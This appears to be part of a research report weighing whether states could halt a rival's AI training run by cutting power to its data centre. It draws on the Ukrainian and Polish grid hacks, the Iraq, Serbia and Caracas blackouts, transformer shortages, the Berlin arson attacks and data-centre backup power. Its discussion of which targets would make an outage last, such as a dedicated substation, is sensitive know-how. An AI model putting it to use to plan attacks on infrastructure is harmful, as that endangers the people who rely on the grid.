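Defenses stopped several of the known attempts. Ukraine's computer emergency response team stopped one in April 2022, Ukrainian officials reported stopping another in September 2023, and security software protected the computers at the large Polish plant. Mandiant's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told The Record that Russian groups kept coming back, and he credited Ukraine's defenders for how isolated the October 2022 attack was.

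Defenses were weaker in other cases. Intruders spent about four months in the October 2022 victim's network, and Ukraine's cybersecurity agency blamed the breach on poor separation between the office and control networks. CERT Polska found that the Polish wind and solar farms lacked basic precautions. The attackers reached the farms' control equipment, but people kept their electricity because the farms could run without remote control and the grid could have managed without them. Better defense explains some of the attacks' failures, but in Poland the attackers' choice of targets probably mattered as much.

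### The cost of getting in

A hacker needs access before an attack, and getting it can take far longer than the attack itself.

| Target | First known sign of intruders | Attack | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian distribution companies | More than six months before | 23 December 2015 | One to six hours without power |
| Ukrainian energy facility | June 2022 | 10 October 2022 | Blackout of unpublished length |
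| Large Polish heat and power plant | March 2025 (possibly a different group) | 29 December 2025 | None |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant | 18 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | None, though the plant stopped briefly |

If one team needed four months for each attack, as in 2022, and worked without a break, it could have carried out about 14 attacks between the invasion and December 2026. If each had cut the power for six hours, the length of the longest outage in 2015, the outages would total 84 hours across 14 places. By comparison, Russian missiles and drones hit power facilities about 200 times in one week of October 2026.

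But Russia has more than one team, and preparation may be getting faster. Proska and colleagues think the hackers may have developed the decisive part of the October 2022 attack in as little as two months. They observe that the later attacks had fewer disruptive steps than those of 2015 and 2016, probably because of the pace of the war. Such attacks take less work but may be easier to recover from. The attackers needed only 11 days at the smaller Polish plant, though they had already broken into a wind farm and reached the plant through it.

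The work of preparing a cyberattack is a good reason why hacking can't match the volume of a bombing campaign, but it doesn't explain why only one blackout caused by hacking is publicly known in almost five years. Even a single team could have attempted many more in that time.

### Missiles as a substitute

Russia may have had less use for hackers once it could bomb the grid. A missile strike doesn't require months inside the victim's network, and it can destroy equipment that a hacker can usually only switch off. Hacking is easier to deny, but deniability is of little use to a government that is openly bombing power stations in the same country.

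The timing and location of the attacks fit this explanation fairly well. Russian hackers caused the blackouts of 2015 and 2016 before Russia began bombing Ukraine's grid. In 2025 their most ambitious known operation against energy companies was in Poland, a NATO member that Russia could not bomb without risking war with the whole alliance. But Sandworm continued to attack Ukrainian companies throughout the bombardment, so missiles have not entirely replaced hacking. The bombing may have shifted hacking toward spying and destroying data, which missiles do badly.

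If the availability of missiles is the main reason, the Ukrainian results understate what hackers could do to a grid when they are the only option. A government that wanted to halt a nuclear-armed rival's AI project in peacetime would be in much the same position as Russia toward Poland. The hackers reached more than 30 sites in Poland, where missiles were not an option, but did not cut off power to any customers.

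The Polish case isn't conclusive either. The attackers chose many small generators that the grid could do without, and they may not have been trying to cause a blackout. A hacker who wanted to stop a data center would choose a target that mattered more to the victim, such as the substation that feeds the data center.

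## Temporary blackouts in war: Iraq 1991, Serbia 1999, Caracas 2026

Three times since 1991, the United States has cut off an enemy's electricity during a military operation while trying, at least at first, to avoid lasting damage to the grid. It did this with its coalition partners in Iraq in January 1991, with its NATO allies in Serbia in May 1999, and in Caracas, Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. In Iraq and Serbia, the attackers went on to destroy equipment. In Caracas, most of the outages reportedly ended within minutes, but some neighborhoods near a military base were probably without power for a day or more.

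A government that wanted to halt an AI data center might also prefer a blackout that is easy to reverse. Such an attack would be easier to defend in public and less likely to provoke a war. But the attacker would have to keep the power off for much longer than these operations required.

### Carbon-fiber weapons

A carbon-fiber weapon, often called a graphite bomb, scatters fine conductive threads over the bare conductors at a power station or switching yard. The threads cause short circuits, and circuit breakers open to protect the equipment. Crews can usually restore power by clearing the threads and closing the breakers. The effect is similar to that of the 2015 hack of Ukraine's grid. The attacker doesn't need months of access to the utility's computers, but must get a missile or an aircraft to the site.

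In 1991, US Tomahawk cruise missiles spread carbon filaments over Iraqi power stations to cause blackouts with little permanent damage, according to an analysis by the Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East. Navy pilots returning to their carriers later dropped leftover bombs on the same sites, causing the lasting damage that the filaments were meant to avoid.

### Orders to spare Iraq's generators

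Before the war, Iraq's power plants could produce about 9,500 megawatts, and demand had never exceeded 5,160, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Coalition planners wanted to force the Iraqi government and armed forces onto backup power without warning, expecting this to disrupt communications and air defenses. Some also hoped a blackout in Baghdad would weaken Saddam Hussein's hold on the country.

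President George H. W. Bush wanted to limit long-term damage to the Iraqi economy, so Brigadier General Buster Glosson, a senior planner, issued guidance to attack transformers, switching yards and control buildings, and to spare the boilers, turbines and generator halls, which take longer to repair. The survey team found that this restriction was "not widely observed", especially in the first week. By the end of the war, the coalition had hit boilers and generator halls about as often as transformers and switching yards.

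Part of the explanation is bureaucratic. Glosson's memo did not reach all the units involved until early February, more than two weeks into the campaign. The coalition had attacked eleven power plants in the first two days, over half of the total it would attack. Planners also often left the exact aiming point to officers further down the chain of command. American targeting officers had learned to prefer large buildings because unguided bombs had often missed small targets, and a generator hall is much bigger than a transformer.

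### Why the coalition kept bombing

The planners also had trouble telling whether the power was off. On 18 January, intelligence analysts worried that the grid was coming back. The planners seem to have had no images of power plants in central or northern Iraq until 21 January, four days after the bombing began. Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, another planner, seems to have become convinced only on 23 January that at least half the system in central and southern Iraq was down.

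In fact, most of the nine plants hit on the first night had stopped supplying the grid. At several of them, including three in Baghdad, most of the generators survived the first attacks and had only lost their connection to the network. Further bombing then damaged these plants badly enough to keep them out of service for the rest of the war. The manager of another plant disconnected it on 19 January although it could still generate power, and analysts could hardly have seen the disconnection in a photograph.

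After the war, intelligence analysts concluded that hitting three major plants at once would probably have shut down the whole grid. Even a grid with so much spare capacity can collapse if it loses several plants faster than the others can make up the difference. Operators can usually restart a collapsed grid if the remaining plants are intact, so such a small attack might have caused only a brief nationwide blackout.

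The coalition wanted to prevent such a recovery while the war lasted. A hydroelectric station near Samarra was apparently idle when the bombing began. After the Iraqis got its generators working in late January, coalition aircraft attacked and extensively damaged it. An attacker that wants to keep the power off has a reason to bomb whatever the defender repairs, and each new attack can make the damage last longer.

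The coalition also bombed oil refineries and fuel stores, partly to deprive backup generators of fuel. It disabled over 90 percent of Iraq's refining capacity, but the country had large stocks of refined fuel. According to the survey, Iraqi forces don't appear to have suffered significant shortages before the war ended. An attacker trying to exhaust a data center's diesel supply could face the same problem.

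### How long Iraq's repairs took

The coalition attacked 18 power plants and nine transformer stations. The US Air Force survey estimates that Iraq lost the use of almost 88 percent of its generating capacity. Griffith's *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994) puts the remaining capacity lower, at under 300 megawatts, or about 3 percent. The difference may come from small plants that the coalition never attacked. The survey counts their output as surviving capacity but says it was probably usable only locally.

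Thomas Griffith, a US Air Force major who had flown in the campaign, puts the number of sorties against electric power at 215, or about five a day over 43 days. That was about 1 percent of all American sorties in the war. An air force that controls the sky can apparently keep most of a country's grid down for six weeks without much effort.

Observers at first expected repairs to Baghdad's main power plant to take two years. By mid-1992, a little over a year after the ceasefire, the plant was reportedly running at 90 percent of its prewar capacity, and the city had no blackouts that summer. The survey cites this speed as evidence that the bombing was not excessive. But the Iraqi government gave Baghdad priority over the rest of the country, so the capital's recovery is weak evidence of how long other places waited. The interruption of water and sewage treatment also contributed to civilian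 deaths after the war, though researchers dispute how many.

The planners had assumed that Saddam Hussein would not long survive a decisive defeat, and that the coalition could then help a new government restore power quickly. He stayed in office, the United Nations kept its sanctions, and Iraq had to make the repairs without the coalition's help. The plan for a short blackout therefore depended on a mistaken political forecast. A government that cut power to a rival's AI project would be making a similar forecast if it expected the rival to concede within days.

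### Who still had electricity

Griffith saw the results firsthand, because Iraqi forces shot him down on 19 January and held him prisoner for 42 days. Most of the places where he was held or questioned had no electricity. But the underground headquarters of military intelligence had light, heating and a working kitchen each time his captors took him there over two weeks. At the intelligence service's regional headquarters, he rode an elevator down to his cell, and guards turned on a generator outside the building when they needed it.

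The American journalist Bob Simon, also a prisoner, reported that the electricity was off when he was held at the intelligence service's headquarters. Both accounts could be true if the public supply had failed and the guards ran the generator only some of the time. Griffith concludes that Iraq's leaders were well protected from the loss of the grid.

He found the same pattern in North Vietnam. American bombing in December 1972 reduced the country's working generating capacity from 115 megawatts to 29, and the government supplied its most important users from what was left and from portable generators. A defender would find it harder to keep an AI cluster running this way. One generator can power an intelligence headquarters, but a 100-megawatt training cluster needs a small power station, and would have used nearly all the power that North Vietnam could generate before the raids.

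### Serbia: from filaments to explosives

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, on 24 March 1999 to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdraw his forces from Kosovo. On the night of 2 May, American aircraft dropped carbon-fiber weapons on Serbian electrical installations. By NATO's account, about 70 percent of the country lost power. The next day, NATO spokesman Jamie Shea said the alliance could now turn off the power whenever it wanted.

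Serbian crews restored most of the supply within about a day. NATO used the filaments again a few nights later, and crews again cleared them. In late May, NATO aircraft began hitting power stations and transformer yards with explosive bombs, which caused damage that crews couldn't simply clear away.

The filaments had worked as designed, causing blackouts that could be repaired quickly. If each filament attack kept the power off for one day, NATO would have needed about 38 successful attacks to black out Serbia from 3 May until it stopped bombing on 10 June. Each attack would also have put aircrews at risk, and the repair crews were getting practice. A single raid that destroyed a transformer could keep the power off for much longer.

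NATO's aims had probably changed too. A blackout of a few hours can confuse an air defense network while bombers pass overhead, but it does little to persuade a government to give up territory. In late May, Shea told reporters that Serbs could have their water and electricity if Milošević accepted NATO's conditions. To use electricity as leverage, NATO had to convince Milošević that his engineers couldn't restore it.

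A government trying to stop an AI project would be in a similar position. If the project's operators resumed training a day after the first blackout, the government would have to repeat the attack many times, accept that it had failed, or damage something that takes longer to fix. Having already taken the risk of attacking, it would find the first two options unattractive and might well choose to do more damage.

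### Caracas: minutes or days?

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces flew into Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the city's lights had been "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that US Cyber Command had helped prepare for the operation, according to IT-Online's *Cyberattack probably took out Caracas power* (2026).

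Anonymous American officials later told the New York Times that a cyber operation had caused the blackout. La Tercera's summary of the Times article, *Cómo fue el ciberataque de Estados Unidos en Venezuela*, says most residents lost power for only a few minutes, while neighborhoods near the military base where Maduro was staying lost it for up to 36 hours. SC Media's summary, *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*, gives up to three days for those neighborhoods. The Times may have revised its figure, or one of the outlets may have made a mistake.

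Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate who now works in Spain but has a team in Venezuela, described shorter outages. She said power returned within minutes in a few areas and within a couple of hours in the others, according to CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*. But the state power company, Corpoelec, was still reporting outages in more than 40 neighborhoods on 4 January. In the same statement, which appears in Alba Ciudad's *Corpoelec denuncia ataque contra el Sistema Eléctrico Nacional durante la agresión estadounidense* (2026), the company said crews had restored five installations and were working on seven more. Corpoelec had a motive to exaggerate the harm, but residents could easily have contradicted a false list of neighborhoods, so some outages probably lasted about a day or longer.

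It is also unclear how much of the city went dark. Trump's description and the newspaper's account suggest most of it. Aguana said there was no widespread blackout, and the monitoring group NetBlocks recorded a loss of internet access only in parts of Caracas. Most people were asleep, so many may not have noticed an outage of a few minutes.

### Hackers or gunfire?

Videos and photographs show serious physical damage to at least three substations, one of them on a military base, including destroyed equipment, leaking oil and what look like large bullet holes. Corpoelec said the attack had put four 69-kilovolt lines out of service. Grid and military experts who reviewed the material for CyberScoop thought this damage alone could have caused the outages. Patrick Miller, who advises utilities on security, questioned why attackers who planned to shoot at the substations would also need hackers.

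Others saw signs of hacking. Videos showed the lights going off at once, without flickering, and several substations had power again within two hours. Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, thought this recovery was too fast for bombed equipment. His argument is reasonable for the substations that recovered quickly, but it doesn't apply to the ones in the photographs. It also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, said spies or Venezuelan accomplices could have flipped the switches by hand.

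SecurityWeek reports that military experts suggested a third possibility in the days after the raid, a graphite bomb. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, lists graphite bombs among the means the operation relied on and treats a cyberattack only as possible. If the Serbian blackout is a guide, though, crews would have needed longer than a few minutes to clear the filaments.

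A combination of cyberattack and physical damage probably caused the blackout. Earl Shockley, a former grid engineer, suggested to CyberScoop that the Americans might have cut the power first and then damaged equipment so that the Venezuelans couldn't restore it quickly. This is speculation, but it would explain why some outages lasted minutes and others much longer. The evidence for a cyberattack remains thin because it comes mainly from anonymous officials, who may have wanted to advertise an American capability. In the weeks after the raid, neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command publicly confirmed that hackers had caused the outage. Corpoelec might not have the data to settle the question.

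Caracas is also a poor test of what hackers could do elsewhere. Venezuela gets 70 to 80 percent of its electricity from one dam, according to RUSI, and its government has neglected the grid for years. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, called it an easy target for hackers.

According to the officials, the American hackers also turned the power back on. This ability would appeal to a government that wanted to halt an AI project, because it could offer to end the blackout as soon as the rival agreed to stop training. But the hackers in Caracas had to control the grid for only a few minutes. To keep a data center without power for months, hackers would need to maintain their access while the utility searched for them, and prevent its crews from closing the breakers by hand, as crews in Ukraine did in 2015.

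### Short blackouts and long training runs

| | What was meant to be temporary | What the attackers damaged | How long power was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | The loss of the public supply, with generators spared | Generator halls and boilers about as often as transformers and switching yards | Most of central and southern Iraq for most of the 43-day campaign; Baghdad's main plant at 90 percent by mid-1992 |
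| Serbia, 1999 | The filament attacks of early May | Power stations and transformer yards, from late May | About a day after the filament attacks; longer where explosives destroyed equipment |
| Caracas, 2026 | The cyber operation, according to US officials | At least three substations | Minutes in some areas; a couple of hours to three days in others, depending on the account |

A brief blackout is useful when it coincides with another military operation. In Caracas, the helicopter raid needed only a few hours of confusion. In Iraq, the planners most wanted the power off in the first days, when coalition aircraft were attacking air defenses and command posts. Even so, the Caracas blackout may have been unnecessary. According to RUSI's commentary, the raid depended on disabling air defenses, which jamming or bombing could have done with or without a blackout.

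A blackout meant to delay a training run usually has no accompanying operation to support, so it has to cause the whole delay, and after a day without power the operators can resume from a checkpoint. Only the attacks that destroyed equipment came close to the six months in Delaney's estimate. Baghdad's main plant needed more than a year to approach full output, and laser-guided bombs put a power plant in Hanoi out of operation for six months in 1972, according to Griffith. These are repair times for power plants, and a data center could get its power back sooner if the grid could supply it from somewhere else.

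Griffith reviewed American attacks on electricity from the Second World War to Iraq and recommended that the United States give them up for the near future. He found that they did not break civilian morale, change leaders' minds or do much to hamper armies in the field. He made one exception, for a long war of attrition against a country that makes its own weapons and gets no outside help, because losing electricity can slow its production.

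Training an AI model resembles that exception in that it uses a great deal of electricity over weeks or months and the attacker wants to delay the product. But Griffith's exception assumes that the attacker can keep the power off throughout a long war and that the defender can't get the product elsewhere. An AI company might be able to move the training run to a data center in another region or an allied country.

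## What makes an outage last: transformers and damaged substations

In 2015, Ukrainian crews took at most six hours to close the circuit breakers that hackers had opened. A utility may wait years for a new large power transformer, but its customers rarely go without electricity that long, because engineers can often repair the old one, install a spare or supply the area by another route. To keep a data center without power for months, an attacker would have to prevent all three.

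### Why a new transformer takes years

A transformer has coils of copper wire wound around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, and the field produces a voltage in the other coil. The two voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns in the coils:

*V₁ / V₂ = N₁ / N₂*

A transformer that lowers 345 kilovolts to 34.5 therefore needs ten times as many turns in its high-voltage coil as in the other.

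Utilities use large power transformers in many combinations of voltage and capacity, and each one also has to fit its site. Pereira (2026) estimates in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* that manufacturers build only about 1.3 of them per design, so a utility can't count on finding a suitable replacement elsewhere. Few American factories make these transformers, and few steel mills make the electrical steel that their cores require. The largest weigh about 400 tons, so moving one takes special vehicles and a route whose bridges can bear the load.

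The wait for a transformer used to be much shorter. American buyers waited 5 to 16 months in 2010, according to trade data cited in Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put the average at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, quotes those figures and mentions one American factory with a five-year wait.

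Recent estimates of the wait for a new transformer vary. EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* gives 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, and 144 weeks for the units that raise the voltage of a power plant's output. By the first quarter of 2026, the wait for those units had passed 160 weeks, or just over three years, according to the business magazine ColoradoBiz. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (May 2026) cites PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives only minimums, more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest, so its figures may not conflict with PwC's maximum.

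Data centers are partly responsible for the shortage. Wood Mackenzie thinks their share of the electrical equipment market could reach 40 percent if they grow quickly, up from just under 2 percent in 2020. Manufacturers are building new factories, but Wood Mackenzie warned in September 2025, in a report quoted by Power Magazine, that long waits would become normal without intervention.

Much of a four-year wait for a transformer is presumably time in a queue. After an attack, a government could move the victim to the front, or take a transformer that a factory was finishing for someone else. In 2010 the wait was 5 to 16 months, which gives a rough idea of how long an order takes without a long queue. That is still about as long as the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate, or longer.

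### Getting the power back without a new transformer

Customers get their electricity back as soon as the quickest remedy works. The length of the outage is therefore roughly

*T = min(repair, spare, reroute, replacement)*

where each term is the time that the remedy would take. If engineers can reroute power in a day, it makes no difference to the customers that a new transformer would take four years.

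This happened in London after an accident in March 2025. A transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation, which supplied part of Heathrow Airport, and the whole substation lost its connection to the transmission network. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* by NESO, Britain's national grid operator, says 71,655 customers lost power from 23:21. By 12:24 the next day, about 13 hours later, the local distribution company had restored power to all but two of the 66,919 customers it supplied directly. NESO found that three data centers also lost their grid supply but kept operating on backup generators.

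Attackers have had similar trouble turning damage into a long outage. In April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The repairs took 27 days, but grid operators prevented a widespread outage by routing power around the site and asking nearby power plants to generate more.

Moore County, North Carolina, had less backup when gunfire damaged two substations on the evening of 3 December 2022, cutting power to about 45,000 customers. Almost all of them had electricity again by 5 p.m. on 7 December, about 94 hours later, according to WFDD's *Power restored to North Carolina county affected by shooting* (2022). About 12,000 had still been waiting earlier that day. Boston 25 News' *Power restored in North Carolina county after substations fixed* (2022) reports that Duke Energy, the utility, had by then repaired or replaced the damaged equipment.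 Duke could hardly have ordered and received new large transformers in four days, so it must have relied on repairs and on equipment it could get quickly. A local cooperative gave its 2,768 affected members intermittent power before Duke had finished, according to Carolina Country's *Randolph EMC Meets Member Needs Following Grid Attack*.

American utilities also share spare transformers. In a 2012 test, the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved a set of emergency transformers designed for easy transport from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in under a week. But a spare must suit the site, and an attack on many substations at once could use up the stock.

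### Two blackouts in Berlin

Within four months, arsonists caused the two longest power cuts in Berlin since the Second World War. They destroyed cables, which are easier to bypass than transformers.

Early on 9 September 2025, a fire at two high-voltage pylons cut off power to about 50,000 customers in southeast Berlin. The grid company, Stromnetz Berlin, restored power to just under half of them by that evening, and to more by switching other parts of the network. The following evening, when a temporary connection failed, 13,700 customers were still without power, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *4. Update* (2025). The last customers got their power back after about 60 hours, through an interim link between two lines. The company had not yet begun to repair the damaged lines, according to its *5. Update / End of power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal* (2025).

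The second fire, on 3 January 2026, cut off about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in the southwest. Frymark's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* puts the number of people affected at about 100,000. The outage lasted around 100 hours, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026), until temporary connections again restored power. The company wrote in *After an arson attack on the power grid* (2026) that the permanent repair would take months.

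Stromnetz Berlin could choose whom to reconnect first. By midday on 6 January, all 74 affected care facilities had power, while about 24,700 households did not, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026). Even with the same priority, a large AI cluster would be harder to supply through a makeshift connection. A 100-megawatt training cluster uses more than six times as much power as 45,000 households, which together use about 15 megawatts on average, at roughly 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year each.

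### What the Berlin letters said about technology

The people who claimed responsibility for the September fire wanted to stop a technology site, the Adlershof Technology Park. Energy Chronicle (2025) reports that their letter named the park as the target and that there was major damage there. L'Indipendente's *A Berlino il sabotaggio del complesso militare ha causato un grande blackout* (2025) describes the park as a military-industrial complex and quotes from the letter, which was signed by "some anarchists". The writers asked residents to be indulgent and said they had not meant to cut off people's homes, but they considered this collateral damage justifiable.

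A group calling itself the Volcano Group claimed responsibility for the January attack. It said its targets were the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. It also called on others to sabotage data centers and the chip industry. The group apologized to poorer residents but not to villa owners, and later wrote that it would have chosen a warmer season if it had known the consequences. DW's *Berlin blackout* (2026) reports that the group said it had not intended widespread blackouts.

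Berlin's interior minister said the security authorities had classed the January letter as authentic, according to The Star's *Berlin power grid attack caused by 'extreme leftists', officials say* (2026), but Computer Weekly cautions that nobody can definitively identify who wrote it. In another statement, people claiming to be the original Volcano Group of 2011 condemned the attack for harming people in their everyday lives.

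If the letters are genuine, the September fire is a real case of attackers cutting the public power supply to stop particular companies. It also left tens of thousands of other customers without power. The January attack is a weaker example, because its target was a gas power plant and AI's electricity use was only one of the reasons for it. The group objected to AI's energy consumption and its use for surveillance, whereas a state enforcing a treaty would be worried about what a particular model could do.

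In an earlier case in the same region, someone destroyed a high-voltage pylon in March 2024, which halted production at Tesla's factory near Berlin and cut power to nearby towns. DW reports that a Volcano Group claimed that attack too. So cutting the public supply can stop a large industrial site, at least one that can't run on its own power.

### Can hackers destroy heavy equipment?

The best-known evidence that cyberattacks can physically damage grid equipment is the Aurora test, which the Idaho National Laboratory ran in March 2007 on a 27-ton diesel generator. Researchers used only commands to push the generator out of step with the grid, and the forces on its shaft wrecked it within minutes. Malware has also damaged spinning machines outside the laboratory, including the Iranian uranium centrifuges that Stuxnet attacked around 2010.

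The Aurora test showed that commands alone could break a rotating machine. It is weaker evidence of how often hackers could do so in practice, because the researchers knew their equipment thoroughly and no one was trying to stop them. The generator also produced only about 2 megawatts, whereas a large power plant produces hundreds and has more elaborate protection.

A transformer has no spinning shaft, so the test doesn't apply to it directly. An electrical fault or a prolonged overload can ruin one, but normally only if its protection fails. Some of that protection is mechanical and works without a computer. An overloaded transformer also heats up slowly, because it contains many tons of steel and oil, so staff have time to react.

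No publicly confirmed cyberattack has destroyed a large power transformer. The 2016 attack near Kyiv may have been meant to damage transmission equipment, but if so, it failed. With so few known attempts, this is only weak evidence that hackers couldn't do it, and a state with the ability might be saving it for a war. Still, a government planning to halt an AI project this way would be relying on something no one is known to have done, and it couldn't easily test the method on a real grid without revealing it.

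### What a longer outage costs the attacker

Physical damage has kept power off for longer than hacking has, but in peacetime the difference is between hours and days.

| | Longest outage for customers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | No widespread outage | 27 days |
| Moore County, 2022 | About 4 days | Done when power returned |
| North Hyde, 2025 (accident) | About 13 hours for nearly all customers | Power returned without the burned transformer |
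| Berlin, September 2025 | About 60 hours | Began after power returned |
| Berlin, January 2026 | About 100 hours | Months |

Delaney's six months is about 43 times as long as the January blackout in Berlin. The outages that lasted for weeks or months came in wars, when the attacker could bomb the grid again before crews finished repairing it, as the coalition did in Iraq. An attacker in peacetime could try to do so much damage in one night that no spares or alternative routes for power were left, but it would probably have to wreck many substations, and a whole region would lose power along with the data center.

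The attacker's best chance is a substation that serves only the data center. If the attacker destroyed every transformer there and no spare fitted, the outage could last more than six months without affecting anyone else. But a company that had ordered transformers for its next site might be able to install those instead. The attack would also be hard to present as milder than an attack on the data center itself, since it would involve explosives or gunfire, possibly within sight of the building.

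An attacker that has destroyed a transformer can no longer end the blackout it caused. The rival could agree to every demand and its people might still wait months for a replacement, so it would have less reason to agree. Supporters of the grid route could argue that a blackout is mild because the attacker can end it, as the American hackers reportedly did in Caracas, but that argument applies only if the transformers survive.

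## What a data center does when the grid fails

Most data centers keep running when the grid fails. Batteries power the computers for the first moments, then diesel generators take over. The fuel on site typically lasts a day or two, much longer than the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 lasted.

At least one of the largest new AI data centers has no batteries or generators for its chips, while others have their own power plants and may hardly need the grid. *B*, the time a data center can run without grid power, therefore ranges from almost nothing to years, and the same blackout could stop one training cluster without affecting another.

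### The first minute

When the grid voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over the load. Most are banks of batteries with electronic switches that act in less than a sixtieth of a second. Meanwhile, the controls signal the generators to start. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that this usually happens without noise or smoke, and that the computers keep working throughout.

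The batteries only have to last until the generators are ready. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, reports in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that some data centers use central battery systems of 2 to 5 megawatts each. A 100-megawatt training cluster would need 20 to 50 of them. Other data centers spread many small batteries among the computer racks, or use a flywheel whose momentum keeps the power flowing while a diesel engine starts. A 100-megawatt cluster uses about 8 megawatt-hours in five minutes and 2,400 in a day, so operators rely on generators for anything longer than a brief interruption.

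The cooling system also needs power. Pumps, fans and chillers can stop when the voltage drops. Without them, densely packed AI chips may overheat within minutes. If the UPS supplies only the computers, operators have little time to start the generators.

### Twenty tankers a day

Standby diesel generators can typically run for 24 to 48 hours, depending on the fuel available, according to BeBeez's *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (2025). This is a rule of thumb from the trade press, and some sites probably store much more fuel.

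Deliveries can extend that time. Let *F* be the fuel on site when the grid fails, *c* the amount the generators burn each day, and *s* the amount that arrives each day. If deliveries fall short of consumption, the site can run for

*B = F / (c − s)*

A data center that starts with 48 hours of fuel and receives deliveries that replace half of what it burns can run for 96 hours, almost as long as the January 2026 blackout in Berlin. If deliveries match consumption, it can run until the generators break down.

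A diesel generator produces roughly 3.7 kilowatt-hours per liter, so a 100-megawatt cluster would burn about 650,000 liters a day, or about 20 road tankers. Over the six months in Delaney's estimate, it would burn about 117 million liters, which would cost about $117 million at a dollar a liter. A company that has spent billions of dollars on chips could probably afford that. The engines are a bigger problem, because manufacturers rate many standby generators for only a few hundred hours of use a year, and six months is more than 4,300 hours.

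### Why backup power fails

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and advises their operators, surveys the industry every year. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports the answers of 129 respondents who were asked to name up to three of the most common causes of their power-related outages over the past three years. They named UPS failures most often (39 percent), followed by failures of the switches that transfer a site from the grid to its generators (34 percent) and generator failures (28 percent).

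In a separate survey by the institute, power was the main cause of 56 percent of operators' most recent damaging outages, up from 45 percent in 2025 (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*). Fewer than 100 operators answered the question in either year, so the increase may not reflect a real change.

Neither survey measures how often backup power fails during a blackout. The institute doesn't count grid failures as a cause of outages, because it expects a resilient data center to treat its own generators as its primary supply. If the grid fails and a transfer switch then jams, the institute counts the outage as a switch failure.

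Operators protect themselves by installing more equipment than they need. In the 2026 survey, 44 percent said they most often had two complete sets of power equipment, and 40 percent said they had one spare unit. Suppose a hall needs ten generators and has eleven, and each one fails to start once in a hundred attempts. The chance that at least two fail, leaving the hall short of power, is

*1 − 0.99¹¹ − (11 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.005*

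or about one in 200. The failure rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that each generator fails independently of the others. In practice, contaminated fuel or a faulty shared switch can disable several at once.

Backup equipment can also cause an outage. In South Korea in 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while it was being removed from a government data center. The fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data, according to Donnellan and colleagues.

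### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grid collapsed across Spain and Portugal. Some regions had no power for almost 24 hours, according to Chemistry World's *Research centres weather unprecedented blackout in Spain and Portugal*. Together, the two countries had nearly 200 data centers.

Most of the important data centers seem to have kept running when the grid failed. emergenCITY's *What happens to the internet when the power goes out*, about research at the University of Kassel in Germany, says core internet services stayed active because data centers switched to emergency power. BeBeez reports that Vodafone Spain said all its data centers remained operational.

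Hours into the blackout, however, diesel generators at one major data center began to fail and part of it lost power, according to Internet Society's *When the lights went out*. The Kassel researchers, probably describing the same incident, found that the failure of one backup system affected global internet traffic more than the blackout itself did.

Small data centers also went offline as the day went on. Beck Peccoz (2025), in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk at a meeting of European network operators, blames the fuel supply. Tanker trucks couldn't refill because filling stations were out of service and traffic jams blocked the roads. The data centers went offline even though the blackout ended within the 24 to 48 hours that reserves usually last. Many operators may not have planned for a longer blackout, since only 65 percent of those in the institute's 2026 outage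 research said their risk assessments covered fuel supplies.

Fuel would be much easier to get in a local blackout. When the March 2025 substation fire closed Heathrow Airport, most of London still had power, so tankers could presumably have reached the three data centers running on generators if the outage had lasted longer. An attacker who cut off only the data center would leave its fuel suppliers with working pumps and clear roads. Blacking out the whole region would make resupply harder, but would also cut power to millions of other people.

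### Data centers that left the grid by themselves

Data centers sometimes switch to backup power even when the grid has not failed. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester broke on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, and the voltage in the area dropped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. Data centers that had been drawing about 1,500 megawatts from the grid switched to backup power.

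NERC found that the data centers' own protection systems, not utility equipment, had disconnected them from the grid. These systems had detected the disturbance and switched the data centers to backup power. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours, mainly because many of the data centers had controls that count voltage drops. If several occur in quick succession, these controls keep a site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

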